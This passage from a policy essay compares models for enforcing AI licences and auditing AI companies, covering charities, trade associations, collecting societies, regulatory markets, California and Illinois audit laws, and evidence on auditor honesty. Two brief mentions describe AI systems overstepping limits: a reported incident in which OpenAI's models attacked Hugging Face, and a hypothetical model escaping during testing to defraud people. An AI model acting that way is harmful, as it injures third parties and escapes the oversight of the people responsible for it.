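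A licence lawsuit can fail if the plaintiff does not prove ownership. The Conservancy paid for a lawsuit in Hamburg by Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, against the software company VMware. Two courts dismissed it because he had not shown precisely enough which parts of the disputed code were his. The Conservancy's case against Vizio has lasted more than five years.

These charities can pursue only a fraction of the violations reported to them. They have also worked on violations that an outsider can see, for example by buying a television, asking for the source code and finding out whether it arrives. Buying a product does not reveal whether another customer used the same model to harass a colleague, so a charity that enforced behavioural-use restrictions would need investigators that the free-software charities never had.

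### A trade association that polices for its members

The BSA is a software trade association founded in 1988 whose members have included Microsoft, Adobe and Autodesk. It pursues businesses that run more copies of its members' programs than they have paid for. The members keep their copyrights and authorise the BSA to act for them, which is the agency route to standing.

Most cases begin with a tip, often from a current or former employee. In the United States the BSA has advertised rewards of up to $1 million, depending on how much the company pays. Its lawyers then write to the company and ask it to audit its own computers, listing every installed copy and the receipt for it. The company usually settles by paying for the past shortfall, deleting the unlicensed copies and buying the licences it needs. A company that refuses the audit risks a copyright lawsuit, in which a court could order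 it to hand over the same information.

The method has worked for decades and in many countries. Its use of employee reports would carry over to AI, because employees often know what their company does with a model when no outsider could. The self-audit would carry over less well, because a company can compare its copies of a program with its receipts, but receipts can't show that nobody used a model for surveillance. The letter's legal threat would also be weaker, since copyright clearly covers the BSA members' programs but may not cover model weights.

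The BSA answers to the companies that sell the software. An AI equivalent run by large developers would probably put their commercial restrictions ahead of the clauses that protect the public, and it would be in an awkward position if one of its members broke another developer's licence. Cooperation among competitors also raises questions of competition law, which the next section covers.

### Collecting societies

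A collecting society manages one kind of right for a very large number of owners. ASCAP, founded in 1914, licenses public performances of music in the United States. Its members, who are songwriters, composers and publishers, elect its board. A bar or radio station buys one licence for the whole catalogue. If a bar plays the music without paying, ASCAP organises the lawsuit. The plaintiffs are normally the members whose songs were played, because they give ASCAP only a non-exclusive right.

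GEMA, the German society, is in a stronger position. Its members grant it exclusive rights, so it can sue in its own name. When a business plays popular music in public, German courts also presume that GEMA manages the rights unless the business proves otherwise. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce. Few individual songwriters could have brought such a case, though this was only a first-instance ruling.

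The RSL Collective applies the same idea to AI training. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in 2025, is a standard that lets website owners attach machine-readable terms to their pages, such as a fee whenever a crawler collects a page or a model uses it in an answer. Website owners can join the Collective, a nonprofit modelled on ASCAP, to negotiate and collect payment together. Its early backers included Reddit and Yahoo, but no major AI developer had agreed to pay when it launched. AI developers are the licensees in this arrangement and content owners are the licensors, whereas under a RAIL licence the developers are the licensors.

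CAITE's host would resemble a collecting society, since both pool rights from many owners. But to enforce behavioural-use restrictions, the host would need the power to refuse or withdraw permission, which regulators have taken particular care to limit in collecting societies. ASCAP's long-standing settlement with the US Department of Justice obliges it to license anyone who asks, and German law puts a similar duty on GEMA. The authorities impose these duties because a body that controls most of a market could otherwise shut people out.

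GEMA's presumption would also be hard to copy. It makes sense because GEMA represents nearly all the popular music that a German business might play. Restrictive licences cover a minority of AI models, so a court would have no reason to presume that an unidentified model belongs to the pool.

### Commercial enforcers

A company can also enforce other people's rights for profit. Firms such as Pixsy and Copytrack search the web for unlicensed copies of photographs, demand payment and keep a share of what they collect, so the photographer pays nothing in advance. These firms show that enforcement at scale is possible when software can find the violations and the claims are simple. Righthaven's lawsuits over newspaper articles failed for lack of standing, which shows that the arrangement needs a real transfer of rights.

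A firm paid a share of the money it recovers will choose cases likely to bring in money. It might pursue a large company that used a model without the commercial licence it needed. It would have little interest in the customer who made humiliating pictures and probably has no money, or in a case where the right result is that somebody stops breaking the licence. A charity could still pay such a firm a fixed fee to look for violations, and decide for itself whom to pursue.

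### Regulatory markets

All the bodies described so far get their authority from people who own rights. Under another group of proposals, government would license private bodies to oversee AI companies. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), first released in 2019, is the most developed of these proposals. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that such bodies would oversee.

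Hadfield and Clark see two deficits in current AI governance. The technical deficit is that legislatures and agencies cannot turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough. Governments have responded by leaving the details to industry standards bodies, which creates a democratic deficit, because many of those details are choices about values. As an example, they point to a 2021 document from ISO, the international standards organisation, that sets out statistical measures of bias in AI. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as discrimination, and the public can ultimately hold them to account.

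Under their solution, government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, then apply for a government licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Regulated companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later. The regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors compliance, and can impose fines if government has authorised it to. Government audits the results and can suspend, restrict or revoke the regulator's licence.

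Competition is meant to attract money and engineers to developing better ways to regulate. A private regulator of self-driving cars might, for example, require access to the cars' data and use machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour before it causes accidents. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies would ever build such tools themselves.

Their most detailed example concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer of a frontier model, including one with open weights, must hire a licensed red-teaming company to attack the model and find its faults. An expert group would judge whether each company applying for a licence does work that justifies high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks cannot make the model help non-state groups produce listed toxins. The group would decide what "high confidence" means and revise its view as it learned more.

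The example also shows that regulating by outcomes is hard. Officials can count car accidents, but years without a biological attack might reflect good red teaming or luck. The expert group would have to judge the quality of the tests instead. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it "remains notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

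Regulatory markets could work well across borders. Suppose seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for unequal treatment of different groups. Some audit the training data, some run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. A company can then pick a regulator that several countries have licensed and deal with one set of methods, even if the countries set different targets. The countries don't have to agree on a common standard, which can be difficult. An effort to harmonise medical device rules failed after twenty years.

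Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition between regulators needs enough customers. If only two or three companies build a type of AI, they can hardly support several regulators. This is a problem for the red-teaming example, since few companies build frontier models. Far more companies use and adapt models under licence, so a market in checking licensees might be easier to sustain.

### Ball's voluntary certification

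*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows heavily from an earlier version of regulatory markets but makes them voluntary. When Dean Ball wrote the paper, he was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for this kind of oversight.

Under his framework, a legislature sets up a commission that licenses private governance bodies. Applicants must show technical and legal competence and independence from industry. Each body publishes safety and security standards. AI developers can choose to join a body, which certifies that they meet its standards and audits them once a year.

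In return, the developer gets a safe harbour from tort liability (liability for civil wrongs such as negligence) when other people misuse its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner could sue the criminal but not the developer. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators aren't liable for frauds that people commit by phone. He also argues that without such a scheme, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first real safety standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived.

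The protection would not cover a developer's own use of a model, for example if a model escaped during testing and defrauded people. It also would not cover claims under statutes, such as those on discrimination and consumer protection, or developers that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as a safe harbour that covers only incidents with less than $500 million in property damage, or a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

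The private body can withdraw the certificate of a developer that breaks the standards. The commission periodically audits and re-licenses each private body, and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring violations. Every developer certified by that body then loses its safe harbour, including those that did nothing wrong.

Ball expects some staff of the private bodies to come from the AI industry and to own shares in AI companies. He suggests making them sell those shares, barring from the boards anyone who recently worked in the industry, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background.

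### Objections to private regulators

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, sets out the main objections in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* (The Dispatch, 2025), which discusses the first version of a Californian bill based on similar ideas. He worries that officials who hand the work to private bodies will have less reason to understand AI, weakening the state when it needs to become stronger. He adds that the safe harbour attracts developers only if they fear the courts, which gives lawmakers a reason to leave liability law unpredictable when they should be reforming it.

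Hadfield and Clark answer part of this in their 2026 paper. They argue that government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, that it would get information from several sources, and that regulators would have a motive to expose rivals that cheat. But they accept that government would still need its own experts and a proper budget, and that their model "cannot fix a lack of political will". They note that credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and that the US aviation regulator had too little money to supervise Boeing properly before the 737 MAX crashes. Given these concessions, much of Leicht's objection remains, because judging whether a private regulator has tested a model well takes much the same knowledge as testing it.

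Leicht also objects that private governance mostly acts after the harm. Nobody can stop a reckless company before it releases a model, and the threat of a lawsuit may not deter developers who believe their product will transform the world and make them enormously rich. Ball calls his framework preemptive because its standards and yearly audits apply before anyone gets hurt. That is true for developers who join and want to stay, but one that never joined, or that lost its certificate, could still release its model and risk being sued. The objection is weaker against Hadfield and Clark's version, in which participation is compulsory and a private regulator might even be able to change a company's algorithms.

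Both critics and supporters worry about a race to the bottom, in which developers choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on quality, since each must achieve the outcomes the government sets to keep its licence. This safeguard works only as well as the government can measure those outcomes. Ball relies on collective punishment. If a lax regulator loses its licence after one client causes a disaster, its other clients lose their protection too, so careful developers should avoid lax regulators.

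But this threat becomes less believable as more developers join the same body, because a commission might hesitate to strip the whole industry of protection in one day over one company's failure. Hadfield and Clark mention limits on each regulator's market share, which would also help here.

### State laws on independent verification

The bill that Leicht criticised was California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney. As proposed in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that certification would have given developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury and property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this an "immunity shield". It noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers,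 and that opponents included the state's Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer lawyers. The Senate's appropriations committee held the bill in 2025.

The bill came back in 2026 in a different form. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a mid-year version would have created a state commission to write two levels of standards. One level covered compliance with existing law, and the other was for systems that went substantially beyond it. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would have acted as "super-auditors" able to assess the higher level. The commission and the two levels were also dropped.

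Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an AI auditor can become an IVO and how it can lose that status. The grounds it is to consider for removal include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

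The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO. California kept the official approval of these private auditors but dropped the safe harbour that was meant to get developers to use them. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers may still want an audit to reassure customers or insurers, but the law gives them only a modest reason to get one.

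California's Secretary of State filed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits, as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains. On 18 November, Newsom released a roadmap for carrying out the state's new AI laws. Fathom (2026) welcomed the roadmap, saying it reflected many of Fathom's own recommendations.

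Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and the law firm Akerman describes it as the first state law to do so. The auditors check whether a developer follows the safety protocols it has published, so a developer with modest protocols could pass easily. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation. Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers postponed its start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

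Virginia has gone the least far. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study how the state might license IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would bring independent verification to the federal level. Fathom (2026) called it the most complete federal framework yet when its sponsors introduced it in July, but it had not become law by early December.

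In late 2026 no state had a working system of licensed private regulators, so there was no track record to judge one by. One early investigation suggests that the regulators' work will be expensive. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 in credits for running models. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

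### What a licence enforcer could borrow

Regulatory markets and Ball's framework both depend on legislation, so a body like CAITE's host could not simply adopt either one. A licence between private parties cannot require a company that never accepted it to hire a regulator. It also cannot create Ball's safe harbour, because the pensioner in the earlier example did not sign the licence, and those who did cannot give up the pensioner's right to sue.

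Some of the parts would still work in a contract. An AI licence could require larger commercial licensees to hire a verifier from a list approved by the enforcer and to submit a certificate each year. The web company that sells pictures made with Stable Diffusion might have to show that it finds and stops most harassment on its site. It could choose between a verifier that samples the pictures and one that tests how the company handles complaints. If a verifier was lax, the enforcer would remove it from the list and all its clients would need a new certificate from another verifier, which is a milder form of Ball's collective punishment. Once California has designated some IVOs, the enforcer could start its list with them.

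The enforcer could also offer its own small safe harbour by promising not to sue certified licensees over violations that they found, reported and fixed. This would protect them only from the enforcer and the developers it represents, so it would be worth much less than immunity from lawsuits by anyone. It would still give companies a reason to look for violations rather than avoid finding out about them.

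Developers could also adapt Ball's periodic re-licensing to a private enforcer by granting it rights for three years at a time and making renewal depend on an outside review. The enforcer could still have standing to sue if its licence is exclusive, because US copyright law treats an exclusive licence as a transfer of ownership even when it is limited in time.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of frontier models, with penalties for commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is on it, much as employers must check that a new employee may work in the country. Buyers would then do much of the enforcement, and officials could halt the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. A licence enforcer could similarly keep a register of derivative models that carry the right terms, and the licence could require companies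 to build only on those. In the earlier example, if the studio had dropped the restrictions, the company would have found that the comic-book version was not on the register. Unlike a statute, this requirement would bind only companies that had accepted the licence, and suspending a model's registration would not stop people who ignored the suspension from running copies on their own machines.

### How the candidates compare

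The ratings below are judgements based on the records and designs described above. The ratings for the state-licensed body are largely guesses, because no such body is operating yet.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Legal powers | Reach across borders | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | High on its own model | Low; its customers may be the violators | Medium; holds all the licensor's rights but seldom uses them | Low for small developers, high for large ones | Low until there is a lawsuit |
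| Community charity | High on copyleft, low on checking conduct | High | Medium; depends on what developers grant | Low; needs partners abroad | Low, but it can take few cases |
| Trade association | High on audits and informants | Low; answers to its members | Medium; acts in members' names | High | Medium, shared by members |
| Collecting society | High on licensing and payment, low on checking conduct | Medium; owners run it under public supervision | High with exclusive rights, but it must license everyone | High, through sister societies abroad | High to set up, low per member |
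| Commercial enforcer | High on finding copies | Low; follows the money | Low without a real transfer of rights | Medium; goes where people can pay | Low for the developer in advance |
| State-licensed private body | Potentially high | Medium; companies pay it, government watches it | High, within its statute | Medium; needs approval in each place | High |

A community charity best suits copyleft and other duties to disclose or pass on terms, because outsiders can often see a violation and the remedy is to comply. For restrictions that protect a business, such as Meta's limit on companies with more than 700 million monthly users, the developer has enough reason to enforce them alone, and smaller developers could share a trade association. A collecting society suits licences that let AI companies train on content for a fee. A commercial enforcer is suitable only for collecting unpaid fees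 of this kind, and only under close supervision. State-licensed bodies suit safety conditions on frontier models, where testing is expensive and the public has an interest whether or not a licence exists.

None of the six suits behavioural-use restrictions well. The nearest match is a charity that holds exclusive licensing rights from many developers and pays approved verifiers to check compliance. It would be independent enough to bring cases that earn no money, and it could pay for the expertise that the free-software charities lack. But it would need far more money than those charities have had, and developers would have to trust it with control over how they license their models.

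## Making the enforcer independent and accountable

A body that held many developers' licensing rights would have power over the companies that use their models, and several groups would want to influence its decisions. Licensees would want lenient findings, a licensor might want the enforcer to spare a valued customer or pursue a rival, and funders could threaten to stop paying. The enforcer is independent if none of these groups can change its decision in a case by giving or withholding something it needs, such as money or future work.

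Independence doesn't guarantee competence, which is the ability to reach the right answer. A retired judge with no technical training might be impossible to bribe and still misread the evidence about a model. Neither independence nor competence guarantees legitimacy, which means that the people a decision affects accept the enforcer's right to make it. In the case of the humiliating pictures, an honest and expert enforcer might conclude that the web company had done enough to prevent harassment, but the colleague in the pictures could still question who appointed the enforcer and whether it had the right to decide.

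Research has little to say about independence from licensors and funders. It has much more to say about inspectors and the companies they inspect.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified them every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

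Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At these prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other half continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

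- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back checks on 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the back checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

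Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back checks at a sample of plants under the old rules, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution. The old-style auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

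Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The improvement was incomplete, since suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit.

The plants responded by polluting less. A survey about six months after the last audits found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at comparison plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

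The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This is probably because of how the regulator responded to violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was only slightly over. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a sanction. An AI enforcer with excellent verifiers but no credible sanctions should therefore expect honest reports and little change in conduct.

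Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take higher pay without doing more work if nobody checked. Back checks would have less effect if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. The timing does suggest that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began.

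Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the back checks were still missing. A former official explained that the regulator had first adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. Without back checks to catch an auditor who takes a bribe, the state-wide scheme may not work as well as the experiment did. Two other Indian states considered similar schemes but did not adopt them.

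### Inspectors who compete for customers

New York State lets private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. The state sets the price of a test, and drivers can choose any garage. A garage that fails a car may lose a customer who would have come back for years of repairs.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million of these tests from 11,423 garages. The pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles. Only 7% of cars failed, so this is equivalent to roughly one in a hundred failing cars passing instead. In total, there were at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years of data.

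Busy areas might differ from quiet ones in other ways, and Bennett and colleagues accept that their results do not definitively prove causation. But three other findings fit their explanation. Pass rates did not rise with nearby competition at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles and so have no customers to lose. New garages, which needed to win customers, responded more strongly to competition than established ones. The effect was concentrated among older cars, whose test was easier to manipulate.

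This last result is worrying for AI, where most tests leave far more room for judgement than a check of a car's diagnostic computer. It also matters for Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, in which companies choose among competing private regulators. Hadfield and Clark expect these regulators to compete on price and efficiency, but New York had fixed the price, which left garages with fewer honest ways to compete. A fixed fee seems to have helped in Gujarat but may have done harm in New York, probably because Gujarat's plants could not choose their auditor. An enforcer that fixes verifiers' fees should therefore also assign the verifiers.

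Audits of factories that supply global brands are a more subjective kind of inspection. The brands set codes of conduct on issues such as child labour and fire safety, and hire private auditors to check that the factories comply. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits by one large auditing company at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. The average audit found 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Better-trained teams reported more violations, and teams that included women reported 5 to 7% more than all-male teams.

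Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory under different conditions, so permanent differences between factories cannot explain these results. But they had no equivalent of the back checks and could only count the violations auditors reported, and a longer list is not always more accurate. The study is therefore good evidence that reports depend on who writes them and who pays, but weaker evidence about which reports were right.

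Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved more when auditors were highly trained or when the brand's programme signalled a cooperative approach, and most when both were true. A verifier can therefore be independent without being hostile to the company it checks.

### What carries over to AI

A verifier that the web company hires, pays and can replace has the same incentive to please its client as an auditor in Gujarat does.

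Compliance is harder to measure for AI than for pollution. Technicians who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit to compare them with, but honest reviewers may disagree about whether a picture is harassment or satire. AI systems also change faster. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the conclusions of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies change their models and software.

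An enforcer can deal with part of this by having a second verifier check some of the same evidence. Suppose a verifier reviews 1,000 pictures from the web company's site and clears 980. The enforcer gives 200 of the 1,000 to a second verifier, who does not know what the first decided. Some disagreement is normal, but if the second verifier often finds harassment in pictures that the first cleared, and rarely clears pictures that the first flagged, the first is probably too lenient. This comparison can reveal a bias towards clients, but not a mistaken idea of harassment that both verifiers share, or pictures that the company kept out of the sample.

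Random assignment also needs enough verifiers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) names six private auditors that evaluate AI models: Apollo Research, Faculty, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, METR and VirtueAI. If the enforcer excluded those with a recent tie to the company being checked, few might remain. But these auditors specialise in advanced models, and much of the work of checking an ordinary licensee is closer to reviewing complaints and records, which far more firms could learn to do.

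An AI verifier may need weeks to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for cases like this, because a new auditor every year would have to repeat the same preparation. The result on returning auditors favours shorter assignments, but the effect was only 4%. Keeping a team for two or three years and then replacing it seems a reasonable compromise.

A court order backed the auditors in Gujarat, but about 30% of the plants in the sample still submitted no audit in a given year. Some disputed that the rule covered them, and others seem to have accepted the risk of a penalty. An enforcer of AI licences could rely only on a contract, which would bind only the companies that had agreed to it.

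### Rules for verifiers

Proposals for independent AI audits predate the current state laws. In 2022, Raji, Xu and colleagues surveyed audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation in *Outsider Oversight*. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI developers to account, and that much depended on how institutions chose, protected and supervised the auditors. Brundage and colleagues took up many of the same themes in a January 2026 proposal. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. Several members of the group work for organisations that test or certify AI, and so could gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to prefer the parts of the proposal supported by outside evidence,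 though not to dismiss the rest.

The best-supported rule is that a company should not choose its own verifier. The approved list described earlier falls short of this because it let the web company pick a verifier it liked. The enforcer should instead choose at random from the qualified verifiers without a conflict of interest, and charge the company a fee based on the size of the job, paid into a pool that funds the verifier. California's ban on payments that depend on an audit's result rules out the crudest kind of corruption, but it does not remove the verifier's hope of being hired again, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

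The enforcer's own staff should not control the draw either. An official who can pick the verifier can favour a friend or assign the toughest verifier to a company they dislike. Software could make each draw and publish a record of it, including any names removed and why.

Consulting work creates a similar conflict. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Josephine Schwab gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while working for it as a consultant. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen slightly more for consulting and other services than for the audit, so a harsh audit would have put more than the audit fee at risk. Neither a verifier nor its parent company should sell anything but verification to companies the verifier might have to check.

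The prospect of a job in the industry can also influence inspectors. Brundage and colleagues call for waiting periods when someone moves between the AI industry and an audit role, in either direction. But many of the people who understand these systems have worked for a developer, so a long ban would shrink an already small pool of candidates. A narrower rule would bar inspectors from cases involving a former employer for perhaps two years, and from joining a company they had recently inspected, while letting them work on everything else.

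Back checks should be part of the scheme from the start, since Gujarat's experience suggests that they are the easiest part to postpone. If they repeatedly show that a verifier's results favour its clients, that verifier should get less work, and eventually none.

Publication makes it harder to hide a bad result. Schwab, writing about New York's law on advanced AI, argues that confidentiality agreements should never keep an assessor's findings from regulators. The equivalent under a licence would be for the verifier to send its full report to the enforcer and the company at the same time. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and would allow a shortened public version without sensitive details. The enforcer should also publish each verifier's overall record, including how often back checks disagreed with the verifier's findings.

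### What accreditation adds

Accreditation means that an outside body confirms a verifier's competence and impartiality. Two international standards are relevant. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. It bars them from consulting on what they certify, requires that someone who did not carry out the evaluation make the final decision, and requires a mechanism for overseeing impartiality in which no single interest dominates. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers bodies that certify a company's AI management system, which is the set of policies and procedures it uses to run its AI work.

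ISO/IEC 17065 is probably the better starting point for licence checks, because an enforcer could write the licence's duties into a certification scheme. A certificate under the other standard would show that the web company has a sensible process for handling risks, but it would give little evidence of whether customers were using the site to harass people.

Neither standard stops a company from choosing and paying its certifier. Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and had the right degrees. Accreditation helps exclude incompetent auditors, but it needs to be combined with random assignment and back checks.

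Somebody must also supervise the accredited verifiers. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw a verifier's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. If such a body existed, a licence enforcer would do better to rely on it than to approve verifiers on its own, because an enforcer that picks the verifiers has some control over what they find.

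### Who appoints the board

No experiment has compared ways of appointing an enforcer's board, so the case for any design rests on judgement. Developers must have some seats, or they would be unlikely to hand over their rights. But if they had a majority, the enforcer would resemble the trade association described earlier and might neglect the clauses that protect the public. Funders should have no seats, because their money already gives them influence.

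One workable division would give a third of the seats to elected developers, with each developer in the scheme casting one vote so that the largest could not dominate. Organisations that represent affected people, such as groups that help victims of online abuse, could fill another third. An outside institution, such as a university or a panel of retired judges, could choose the rest. Long, single terms would help members act independently, because they would not need to please anyone to be reappointed.

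This arrangement would give the person in the pictures an indirect voice. It would not make the enforcer democratic, because somebody must still decide which organisations represent the people affected. Publishing the reasons for decisions and consulting openly on new guidance would help, but a private body will probably never have the legitimacy of an elected legislature, which is a good reason to confine it to enforcing the terms in the licences.

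The board should set policy and leave individual cases to staff. If developers' representatives could vote on whether to pursue a competitor, the enforcer would risk antitrust liability as well as its reputation. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after a volunteer official helped misuse its safety code to harm his employer's competitor.

### Hydrolevel and the boiler code

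The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a nonprofit that writes technical standards, mostly through volunteers from industry. Most US states had written its boiler code into law. Part of the code covered devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the 1960s a smaller firm, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a short time delay, and in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

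A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He, his colleagues and the subcommittee's chairman met and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay would comply. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who prepared the reply. The reply, sent on ASME's letterhead, suggested that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product. ASME later issued a correction, but Hydrolevel never recovered.

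Hydrolevel sued under US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three. ASME was liable even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it, because the volunteers had appeared to speak with its authority, which made the letter so damaging. The Court said that a standards organisation can be "rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity" and reasoned that liability would encourage such organisations to supervise the people who act in their name.

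The same thing could happen to an AI enforcer. An engineer from a large developer might sit on its technical committee, help a colleague write a query about whether a rival's fine-tuning method complies with a licence, and then draft the committee's informal reply. The developer's sales team could then show that reply to the rival's customers. Under *Hydrolevel*, the enforcer could be liable even if its directors knew nothing about this. US antitrust law triples the damages, which could easily bankrupt a charity.

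In 2004, Congress softened this rule for standards organisations that notify the government of their activities, limiting their liability to ordinary damages. An enforcer could not rely on this protection, because suing violators may not count as writing or applying a standard. It would be safer to prevent the problem by banning informal rulings, requiring two people without a conflict of interest to sign each interpretation, and publishing every question with its answer.

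### The dressmakers' private court

The guild in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) was even closer to a common enforcer. Its members designed and made women's clothes, and competitors were copying their designs and selling the copies cheaply. Copyright and patent law offered little protection, so the members organised their own enforcement. They refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies, and about 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, and it ran one tribunal to decide whether a dress was a copy and another to hear appeals. It also inspected its members' accounts and fined those who broke the rules.

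The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, ordered the Guild to stop, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. The Guild's members sold more than 60% of the more expensive dresses in the country, so a shop they refused to supply would suffer badly. The Court described the Guild as "an extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals for punishing violations. It would not consider whether the system was a reasonable response to copying. It said that even if copying had been illegal under state law, the members could not combine to punish it themselves.

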